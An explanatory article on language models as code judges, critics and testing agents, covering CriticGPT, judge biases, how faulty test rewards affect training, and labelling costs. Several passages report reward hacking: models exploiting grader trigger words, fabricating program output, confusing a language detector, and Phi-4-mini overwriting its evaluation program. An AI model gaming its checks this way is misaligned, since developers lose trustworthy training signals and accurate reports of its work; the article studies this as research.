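A language model can check code as a judge, a critic or a testing agent. A judge picks the better of two answers or decides whether a single answer is correct. A critic writes out the faults it finds, and a person or another model decides what to do about them. A testing agent writes its own tests, runs them and reports the results. Given the two versions of `n_lists`, a judge might return only "A". A critic might write that `[[]] * n` repeats a single list. An agent could append to the first of three lists and print them all. Anyone can rerun the agent's test, and a programmer can look up the critic's claim about Python, but checking the judge's "A" means redoing the work.

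### OpenAI's CriticGPT

The `n_lists` example comes from the best-known study of critics, published by McAleese and colleagues in June 2024. The study describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then comments on passages it quotes from the answer.

Training CriticGPT required code with known faults, so contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

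For comparison, the researchers had people review the same kind of code. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a review.

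McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the models beat the contractors, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the library involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. They say some people could surely beat the models. But the contractors were typical of the people whose labels trained ChatGPT, so the result is a reason to doubt those labels.

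Planted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, so the study also tested CriticGPT on bugs that annotators had found in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of these comparisons, even though a person had found every bug in the set.

The critics also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. For example, CriticGPT's review of the `/safedir` function also warned that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers could adjust the length, but they didn't know which length would produce the best labels.

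In another test, contractors wrote reviews by editing CriticGPT's comments. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted comments but added them less often, so they probably didn't catch most of the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to use such critics in its labelling, and acknowledged that trainers sometimes mislabelled code after reading about bugs the critic had invented. The researchers did not test whether the assisted labels led to a better model, because the experiment would have cost too much.

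### The second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

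The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% appears to cover only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, whereas the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had flagged half of the answers, for example, the 24% would amount to 12% of the whole set. Some contractors may also have lowered a good answer's rating because of a convincing but false critique. Most of the tasks did not involve code, so neither figure is an error rate for code labels.

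### Models choosing between two programs

In CodePrefBench, also from 2024, developers judged correctness better than language models did. Liu and colleagues gave both the same pairs of programs, and the models had to choose by reading the code, without running anything.

| Pairs | Developers | Best existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 68.9% (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 81.2% (Mistral Large 2) |
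| Security | 59.7% | 99.5% (Mistral Large 2) |

The smallest models, with 12 billion parameters or fewer, scored about 50% on correctness, the same as guessing. The published share of undecided answers implies that even Llama chose the wrong program in about 28% of the correctness pairs, compared with about 6% for the developers.

The models' security scores are less impressive than they look, because an automatic scanner had found the weakness in each vulnerable program. A model could succeed by recognising the same well-known dangerous patterns that the scanner looks for. The scores don't measure whether it would find a weakness that the scanner misses.

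Liu and colleagues normally removed comments from programs before showing them to the models. When they left the comments in for two small judges they had trained on comment-free code, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one judge and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. They suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code seem right.

### Why the two studies point different ways

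The people in both studies could run code and the models could not, so that alone can't explain the difference. But running code probably helped people more in CodePrefBench. A developer with two short programs can run both on the same input and compare the results, while a reviewer with one longer answer has to think of an input that exposes the bug and know what the result should be.

The scoring also differed. In OpenAI's main test, a review succeeded if it mentioned the planted bug, even if it also made false claims, so a model that listed many possible faults had an advantage. In CodePrefBench, a model that wrongly suspected a fault in the correct program could choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues also took the majority verdict of three developers, whereas each of OpenAI's reviewers worked alone.

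An experiment in the OpenAI study supports this explanation. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard contest problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that people struggled to recognise, and the critic couldn't spot those bugs either.

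The choice of programs may also have lowered the models' scores. Every correct program in CodePrefBench's correctness pairs was human-written, so a judge biased against human-written code would score lower.

### Do judges underrate human-written code?

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found signs of such a bias. They had eight models judge Java and Python functions written by people and by the same eight models. The judges saw the task description and one function, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. For Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

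All eight judges underrated the human-written functions, but the way the study measured bias made this almost inevitable. The study subtracted the share of functions that passed their tests from the share that each judge accepted. Every human-written function in the set passed, so the result could only be zero or negative. Many model-written functions failed, which left room for judges to overrate them.

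It is fairer to compare only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions and 28% of all correct Java functions. The 28% includes the human-written ones, so the rate for correct model-written functions must be lower, at roughly 20% based on the published averages.

GPT-4-turbo therefore judged correct human-written code more harshly than correct model-written code. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. But task difficulty may also explain the difference, because the human-written functions covered every task, while the correct model-written ones covered only tasks that a model had solved.

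The researchers also examined a sample of the eight judges' mistakes. When judges rejected correct code, the most common reason (33%) was an invented fault, such as a complaint about a line that wasn't in the function. When they accepted wrong code, they had most often missed a bug (37%). In 27% of those cases, the task description was ambiguous, so a human reviewer might have made the same mistake.

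### What else changes a judge's verdict?

A judge that understood a program would give the same verdict on any equivalent version. Crupi and colleagues tested this with 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and the older GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted. They rewrote each one without changing what it did, for example by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

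They also used an automatic tool to plant a bug in each function, and GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. It did much worse on wrong Java functions that models had written themselves, accepting half of them. Bugs planted by a tool may be easier to spot. CriticGPT may also be worse at finding natural bugs than planted ones, although OpenAI's contractors deliberately made their planted bugs difficult to find.

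Details unrelated to correctness can also change the verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that, in experiments in five programming languages, judges rated code more favourably when it had longer variable names, a claim of authority, or a comment affirming that the code was right. Lengthening the names had an effect from as few as two characters. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and the researchers' attempts to correct the biases did not remove them. A model trained on such a judge's labels could learn to add comments claiming that its code handles all edge cases when it doesn't.

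Swapping the order of the two answers can also change a judge's accuracy substantially. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. It found this effect and so averaged the results over both orders. A developer can also run the judge in both orders when labelling and discard any pair on which the verdict changes.

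Judges in that study did better when they compared two answers than when they scored each separately. Models that reason at length before answering did best. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat models of up to 70 billion parameters that were trained specifically as judges.

Jiang and colleagues also found that judges did better with the full answer, including its comments and explanation, than with bare code. This differs from Liu and colleagues' result, but the two studies compared different kinds of pairs. Both answers in each of Jiang and colleagues' pairs came from the same model, so neither was likely to have much better comments, and a judge could spot a mistaken plan from the explanation. In CodePrefBench, comments could make the model's wrong program look better than the person's correct one. Also, the two judges that did worse with comments were small models trained on code without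 comments.

Evidence that judges favour code from their own developer's models is weaker. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own functions slightly more than other models', but Crupi and colleagues found the effect negligible. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compares scores from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 pieces of work. GPT-5 scored code from all three companies' models higher than Sonnet did, by 0.67 points for Anthropic's and 1.08 for Google's. The paper presents this as evidence against favouritism, but the gap would also be smallest for Anthropic's code if Sonnet slightly favoured it, and 30 cases are too few to tell.

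Better models have not removed the general problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges on software tasks, says earlier research shows that verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the prompt wording.

### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to judge?

Zhang tested newer judges, which read code without running it, on wrong programs that had passed the original MBPP tests. Each judge's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. On programs written by two very small models, GPT-5.6 scored about 96% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%.

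Two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, then judged their own programs and each other's. All four scores were between 59% and 64%. Each model did about as badly on the other's mistakes as on its own, so favouritism doesn't obviously explain the low scores. The stronger models' mistakes seem to have been harder for both to recognise. GPT-5.6 did better on them, but still much worse than on the small models' mistakes.

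Even these low scores may overstate how well the judges would do at preference labelling, which requires telling apart two answers to the same task. Most of the wrong programs had no correct program for the same task in the comparison, so the judges may partly have recognised which tasks had weak tests. Zhang calls the experiment exploratory, and it covers only a few judges and one set of short exercises. It is still a reason to measure a judge's accuracy on answers from the model whose work it will label.

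### Agents that test before they judge

BigCodeArena's researchers found that most judges agree with people more often when they see a program's output. Someone has to choose the program's inputs, and a testing agent can do this itself. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Arbiter that reads a contest problem and one program, then writes and runs tests in a sandbox. It never sees the official tests or a correct solution. If it rejects a program for anything other than a compile error, it must supply an input meant to make the program fail. A separate system then checks whether the input is allowed and whether the program fails on it.

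The comparison of Arbiter with other models used 900 programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The last column also includes programs from a second benchmark.

| Model | Runs its own tests? | Right verdicts, easier problems | Right verdicts, harder problems | Wrong programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | No | 66.4% | 64.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Yes | 85.6% | 65.3% | 40.6% |
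| Arbiter (Qwen3.6-35B after training) | Yes | 94.2% | 84.5% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 74.9% | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 96.3% | 77.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 94.8% | 82.4% | 75.7% |

Two-thirds of the Olympiad programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 66.7%. Without tests, Qwen did no better. Running tests made it much more accurate on the easier problems, but on the harder ones it also needed training. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, broke more wrong programs just by reading them than Arbiter did by running tests.

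The second benchmark includes 1,046 programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Arbiter found a breaking input for 50.7% of these and Claude Opus 4.8 for 67.1%. Models can therefore find many faults that a test suite misses.

But running tests can also give a model false confidence. On the same 1,046 programs, all of them wrong, the untrained Qwen rejected 87.6% without tests and only 67.4% with them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 73.1% to 63.2%. The models probably tried some inputs, found no failure and treated this as evidence that the program was correct, as annotators often do. The higher rates without tests don't necessarily reflect skill, since Qwen could rarely show how a program failed without running tests.

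Training can also teach an agent to skip testing. Deng and colleagues first rewarded their model only for the right verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by usually answering "wrong". Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

The final version earns only 0.05 points for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 if its input breaks the program. It earns smaller rewards for a working and permitted input and for naming the type of failure. Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00, because no single input can prove that a program is right, so the model can still guess when it accepts. In a test on the harder problems, a version trained with these rewards was right about 78% of the time when it accepted a program, and it rejected 23% of correct programs.

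Agents can also check changes to real projects. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes SWE-Judge, which compares the code with the task's requirements, checks that the project can run, and then runs tests. If a coding agent's own tests are poor, SWE-Judge improves them using the project's official tests. It therefore depends on the official tests, and could still reject a correct repair if they impose an unjustified requirement.

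Deng and colleagues could confirm that an input made a program fail because programming contests have exact rules for inputs and a trusted solution to compare with. Ordinary coding requests usually have neither.

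## What do wrong labels do to the trained model?

Developers train on labels from tests, people and model judges even though all three make mistakes. The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether it is random or persistent. A brief network failure causes a random error, because the harness rejects a correct program that it would accept a minute later. A persistent error recurs whenever a model writes the same code. For example, the equality test always accepts `[[]] * n`.

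Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to a task. Half are correct, and the other half are split evenly among five different bugs. The tests accept all the correct answers and 100 of the 500 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 20%. The developer trains the model to reproduce the answers that passed, in the same proportions, and then repeats the process.

If the errors are random, the tests accept about a fifth of the wrong answers, whichever bug they contain. In the next round, the model writes 833 correct answers and 167 wrong ones, and the tests accept only 33 of the wrong ones. If the errors are persistent, the tests always miss one bug and always catch the other four. In the next round, all 167 wrong answers contain the missed bug, so the tests accept them all.

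| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Persistent error | 50% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Both cases start with a false positive rate of 20%, so a developer who measured only the rate would expect the same outcome. With the persistent error, the rate rises to 100% after one round because the model no longer makes the mistakes that the tests catch.

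The missed bug can even end up in most of the model's answers. If a time limit also rejected 5% of correct programs, while the buggy programs ran faster and always finished in time, the share of correct answers would fall slowly and drop below half in round 32.

Persistent false negatives are often less harmful. If the tests reject every correct program that uses a certain function name, the model can learn to use another name. False negatives prevent the model from learning to solve the problem only if the tests reject every correct solution it can write.

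### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted test results while training models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Their main model, Qwen3 8B, trained on 374 exercises with three tests each, and its reward was the share of tests it passed. The model wrote a group of answers to each exercise. The researchers then reversed every test result in the group with a fixed probability, making a new random draw each time an exercise came up.

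They scored the trained models on 90 other exercises with the uncorrupted tests. The model trained without noise scored 89.0%. The average score stayed within one percentage point of this at the noise rates they tried from 5% to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially from 40% upwards.

Plesner and colleagues don't claim a threshold for how much random noise training tolerates, because their results are too uncertain to support one. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Later papers, including Zhang's, still cite the study as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% random noise with little loss.

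The model can still learn because reversing a whole group turns each answer's training signal A_i into −A_i. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is

(1 − p)A_i + p(−A_i) = (1 − 2p)A_i

In the earlier example, where two of eight answers passed, the passing answers received +1.73 and the failing ones −0.58. With p = 0.2, these become +1.04 and −0.35 on average. The signal is weaker but has the same direction, and it disappears only at p = 0.5. (The simple formula no longer holds exactly when the training method limits the size of each update.)

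Errors that affected single answers or single test results did more harm. At a noise rate of 10%, they lowered the best scores of two models by 3.0 to 4.6 points, though the researchers ran most of these settings only once or twice. Such errors can put a wrong answer above a correct one in the same group, while a full reversal keeps all the information about which answers differ.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general condition for random errors. It depends on the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. With a as the false positive rate and b as the false negative rate, this is

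J = 1 − a − b

If J is above zero, random errors mainly slow the model's learning. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is below zero, the model gets worse. Experiments on programming tasks showed the predicted change at zero. With the rates used in the earlier calculation, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, J is 0.75, well above zero.

Slower learning still matters to a developer who can do only a fixed amount of training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, compare two results from those programming experiments in which J was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards. False positives therefore seem to lower the score more than false negatives, even when J is the same.

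Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. In a mathematics experiment that the survey cites, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed.

The errors of real checks are also less random than these experiments assume. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines whether a check tends to make the same mistake on several answers to one prompt. Gupta and Joshi report its result as a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers, where independent errors would give 0. They add that some prompts may be harder to check, which could explain part of the correlation.

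### What happens when a model can trigger the error?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted persistent errors in a program that marked arithmetic answers. The models solved problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers could track true accuracy throughout training. The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when the program marked without errors.

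| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Falls almost to zero |

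The models learned to avoid the false negatives. When the marker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector give wrong results. Egashira and colleagues note that a model could not avoid the errors this way if the marker rejected every answer to a whole class of questions, because the model would get no useful signal about them.

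The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. When the trigger was "Certainly", a model began its answer with the word and then usually solved the problem correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% when the grader made no errors.

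To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues used many three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they calculated the average training signal that a faultless marker would have given to answers containing it. A positive average means the phrase tends to appear in better answers. Common phrases with a negative average made accuracy collapse, while common phrases with a positive average made it level off. Rare phrases with a negative average mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

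The marker's error rate at the start of training did not predict how well the trained model did. In one experiment, the researchers made the marker accept wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range it accepted. The marker made fewer errors at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to aim too high or too low.

Using a faultless grader on one training step in ten prevented most of the early levelling-off, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

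These experiments used planted errors and simple arithmetic, and Egashira and colleagues name code as a next step. A flaw in a test harness could have a similar effect on code, because the same trick may work on every task. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of LeetCode programming problems. But in another study Gupta and Joshi cite, only two of eight models learned to cheat without first seeing examples.

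### Weak and faulty tests in code training

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with kinds of faulty tests found in real collections of programming problems. To study the effect of false negatives, they added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed some of the tests. The model stopped improving early, at a lower level than it could otherwise have reached. They suggest that the model abandoned correct methods because the faulty tests had rejected them, and then no longer had those methods for similar problems in the evaluation.

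To study false positives, the researchers added problems with weak tests, including unfiltered problems from the sources behind DeepCoder, another coding model. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore unusual inputs or use slow methods that only stronger tests would reject.

These results suggest that bad tests can do harm, but they don't show how much. The text gives no figures for either effect, and the explanations are guesses. The added problems may also have differed from the original ones in difficulty or subject, so the tests may not have been the only cause.

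Zhang ran a cleaner comparison between two sets of training runs that differed only in their tests. Both used the same 250 MBPP exercises, settings and amount of computing. One set rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the much larger set of extra MBPP+ tests. Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps each time.

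Zhang then tested the models on 292 exercises that they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, always using the extra tests. The models trained with stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the others, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided before the experiment to treat any gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small. Both sets of models improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP exercises, so a failure to learn does not explain the small gap.

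The original tests had still rewarded a lot of wrong code. During training, the pass rate was 8.37 points higher on the original tests than on the stronger ones. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. As noted earlier, about 48% of those that failed were actually wrong, so roughly 7% of all rewards went to wrong programs.

Two smaller models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results. Zhang confirmed that 45.37% and 62.78% of their false positives, respectively, were wrong, although the check was least thorough for Llama.

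### Why did the wrong rewards do so little harm?

Zhang's evidence suggests that the training preserved mistakes the models already made, without teaching them new ones. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about as high in the first steps as at the end. On nine of 11 exercises where false positives kept recurring, the false positives from the untrained models gave the same characteristic wrong result at least as often as those from the trained models. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs verified as wrong were different, so the model had not converged on one trick.

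When correct and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones. This is why the missed bug in the opening calculation kept the same share. However, in about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra tests. In those groups, all the positive signal went to programs that were often wrong.

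The results may differ from those of the arithmetic experiments because of how widely each error applied. The word "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, so a model could learn it once and use it everywhere. The mistake that a weak MBPP test accepts is usually specific to that exercise. Chen and colleagues' problems may fall in between, because skipping unusual inputs could earn a reward on many weakly tested problems. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly, but Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

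### Can a developer predict where wrong code will pass?

Zhang also tested an audit that a developer can run before training. The untrained model writes 16 answers to each exercise, and a harness runs both sets of tests on them. The audit takes the answers that pass the original tests, and its score is the share of those that fail the extra tests. If ten answers pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the score is 40%.

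For 216 exercises, Zhang compared this score with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the exercises identically, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. False positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on exercises the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The correlations for the other two models were 0.81 and 0.70.

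A developer could use these scores to decide which tests to repair. According to Zhang, fixing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives, although in some of those cases the extra tests are what need fixing.

But 16 answers are too few to establish that an exercise has no weak tests. The programs from training later exposed weak tests in 74 exercises where the audit had found none. The audit also needs a stronger set of tests to compare against, which many tasks lack. It can predict where false positives will occur but not how much harm they will do. On the held-out exercises that it flagged, training with weak tests left the main model 1.6 points behind but the DeepSeek model 1.4 points ahead.

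### Why the conclusion may not hold for larger models

Zhang's result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained briefly on short exercises. The published totals imply that each run produced 6,400 programs in groups of eight, so the model trained on each exercise only about three times. That gives a persistent labelling error little chance to build up.

Zhang repeated the experiment with 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models and again found no growth in false positives. That result is fairly strong for DeepSeek, but Zhang could easily have missed a moderate increase in the Llama runs. The longer runs also used the same 250 exercises.

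A more capable model may be better at finding faults in its tests, and a longer task gives it more ways to pass the tests without doing the work. The experiment could also have missed a real effect, because five runs per version were too few to reliably detect gaps of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Studies of larger models don't yet fill these gaps. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few went beyond 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies on the effect of faulty checks in multi-step tasks such as repairing real software. Audits of SWE-Gym and similar collections show how often the tests accept wrong repairs, but they can't show how much training on them harms a model.

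### Do the results apply to reward models and DPO?

Most of this evidence comes from RLVR, where a harness checks new answers throughout training. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs, so if an annotator misclicks, training reuses the wrong label on every pass through the data. Random mistakes can therefore average out only across many similar pairs, not across repeated passes over the same pair.

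*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) states that standard DPO is not robust to wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a correction for random ones. If someone has swapped each label with probability ε, and L is the usual penalty for a pair, the corrected penalty is

[(1 − ε) × L(recorded label) − ε × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

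With the scores from the first example, the penalty for the two versions of `n_lists` was 0.20 if the label favoured the correct version and 1.70 if it favoured the faulty one. With ε = 0.2, the corrected penalties are −0.30 and 2.20. If 20% of labels are wrong, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, the same as with perfect labels. The correction fails at ε = 0.5, where the labels carry no information.

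The correction doesn't help if annotators consistently make the same mistake. If they all miss the bug in `n_lists` and choose the shorter program, nearly every label on comparisons with this bug will be wrong, even if only 20% of all labels are. A model trained with a correction based on the overall rate would still learn to write `[[]] * n`.

Corrections for RLVR have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested corrections in mathematics training where the check randomly accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. Corrected training gave results close to those of training with clean rewards. But according to Gupta and Joshi, one of the paper's two corrections failed in a later study where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true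 error rates.

Experiments on DPO often use random swaps too. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, compares training methods on general conversation data after randomly swapping up to 30% of the pairs. Such experiments are useful for studying accidental mistakes, but they are a poor guide to code labels when annotators or tests keep missing the same bug. The 15% figure from RLVR is not a safe limit for DPO either, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time training returned to a problem.

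During DPO on a fixed dataset, nobody scores the model's new answers, so the model can't learn by trial and error which mistakes the check accepts. This protection weakens if the developer repeatedly collects new answers and labels them with the same faulty check.

A reward model offers no such protection, because it scores new answers throughout training. It also tends to repeat its errors. If it learned from the labels that confident comments are a sign of correct code, it will overrate answers with such comments across many different prompts. This kind of error is closer to the "Certainly" experiment than to a weak test for one MBPP exercise. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which the reward imitated annotators' simple tests, also suggests that training can exploit repeated errors like these.

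Plesner and colleagues ran a related test on code, although they used prompted model judges, not reward models trained on preferences. They replaced the harness with a judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% when the harness ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. The smaller judge's scores kept rising during the decline, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the model was still improving. They did only one run with each judge, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates, so the experiment can't show which kind of mistake caused the decline.

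## What does each check cost, and how can they be combined?

Having three programmers compare one pair of answers costs as much as having a model judge several hundred pairs or running more than a thousand in a sandbox. However, running code only settles a comparison if somebody has built an environment and written tests, which can cost more than the reviewers.

### What people cost

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the three developers needed 23.4 person-minutes per pair. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take 3,900 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work for 20 people. The developers averaged 6.8 minutes on correctness and 9 minutes on efficiency and security, where they scored lowest.

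Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at $6.1 a pair, using California's minimum wage of about $15.60 an hour. Programmers earn far more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a median wage of $64.44 an hour for May 2025. The labelling company DataAnnotation advertises rates from $50 to more than $100 an hour on its recruitment page, *Coders*.

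| Hourly rate | One pair | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $15.60 (implied by the published estimate) | $6.10 | $61,000 |
| $50 (DataAnnotation, lower rate) | $19.50 | $195,000 |
| $64.44 (US median) | $25.13 | $251,000 |
| $100 (DataAnnotation, higher rate) | $39.00 | $390,000 |

The published estimate is therefore probably three to four times too low for US programmers. Even the higher figures leave out management, software and the labelling company's margin. The calculations below use $64.44.

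Careful review costs even more. OpenAI's contractors took about fifty minutes to review one answer, which comes to about $54, or $107 for a pair.

### What running the code costs

Sandbox time is cheap. E2B, the service behind BigCodeArena, charges about $0.109 an hour for its default sandbox, or about $0.009 for five minutes. Modal, another provider, charges about $0.013 for five minutes with the same processor and memory allowance. Running both answers in 10,000 pairs for five minutes each would cost about $180 at E2B. This would take 1,667 hours of machine time, but 200 sandboxes running in parallel would finish in a little over eight hours.

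The amount of memory can change the cost of running code. OpenAI charges $0.03 for a 20-minute session in a container with 1 GB of memory and $1.92 for one with 64 GB. For 10,000 pairs, at two sessions per pair, the total is $600 with 1 GB and $38,400 with 64 GB.

Preparing the task is the larger expense. Liu and colleagues describe set-up as an obstacle but don't say what it costs. Public figures for building environments and writing tests are scarce, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

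A developer pays for this work once per task, not once per answer. If preparing a task costs F, m pairs use it, and each pair costs v to run, the cost per pair is

F / m + v

Suppose a programmer needs two hours to build the environment and write the tests, so F is $129. If the tests check only one pair, they cost five times as much as three human reviewers. They are cheaper than the reviewers for six or more pairs, and at 1,000 pairs they cost about 15 cents a pair. Tests therefore suit exercises that a model attempts many times. A prompt from a real user's conversation may produce only one pair, in which case human reviewers are usually cheaper.

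A model can write the tests for much less, but many will be wrong, as Rajan found. The developer still needs either a correct program to expose the bad tests or a person to read the tests.

### What a model judge costs

The price of using a model depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. In the data that McAleese and colleagues used to train CriticGPT, questions averaged about 100 tokens and answers 300 to 400, so a question with two answers typically has fewer than 1,000. We assume that instructions and program output bring the input to 2,000 tokens, and that the judge writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict.

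Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with half off for requests that can wait. At the discounted rate, judging a pair in both orders costs about 7 cents, or $680 for 10,000 pairs. The same work at OpenAI's half-price rates costs $1,700 with GPT-6 Astra and $17 with the small GPT-6 Luna. Most of the cost is for the judge's reasoning, so asking for a verdict without reasoning saves money but may reduce accuracy.

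An agent that runs its own tests costs more. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58.

| | Three human reviewers | Tests in a sandbox | One model judge, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 23.4 person-minutes | Seconds to minutes of machine time | Seconds to minutes |
| Money per pair | About $25 | About $0.02, plus a share of the cost of preparing the task | About $0.07 |
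| Code covered | Anything the reviewers understand | Code with a working environment and tests | Anything that fits in the model's input |
| Typical errors | Accepting code that works on a few easy inputs | Accepting bugs on untested inputs, rejecting valid alternatives | Inventing faults, trusting reassuring comments |
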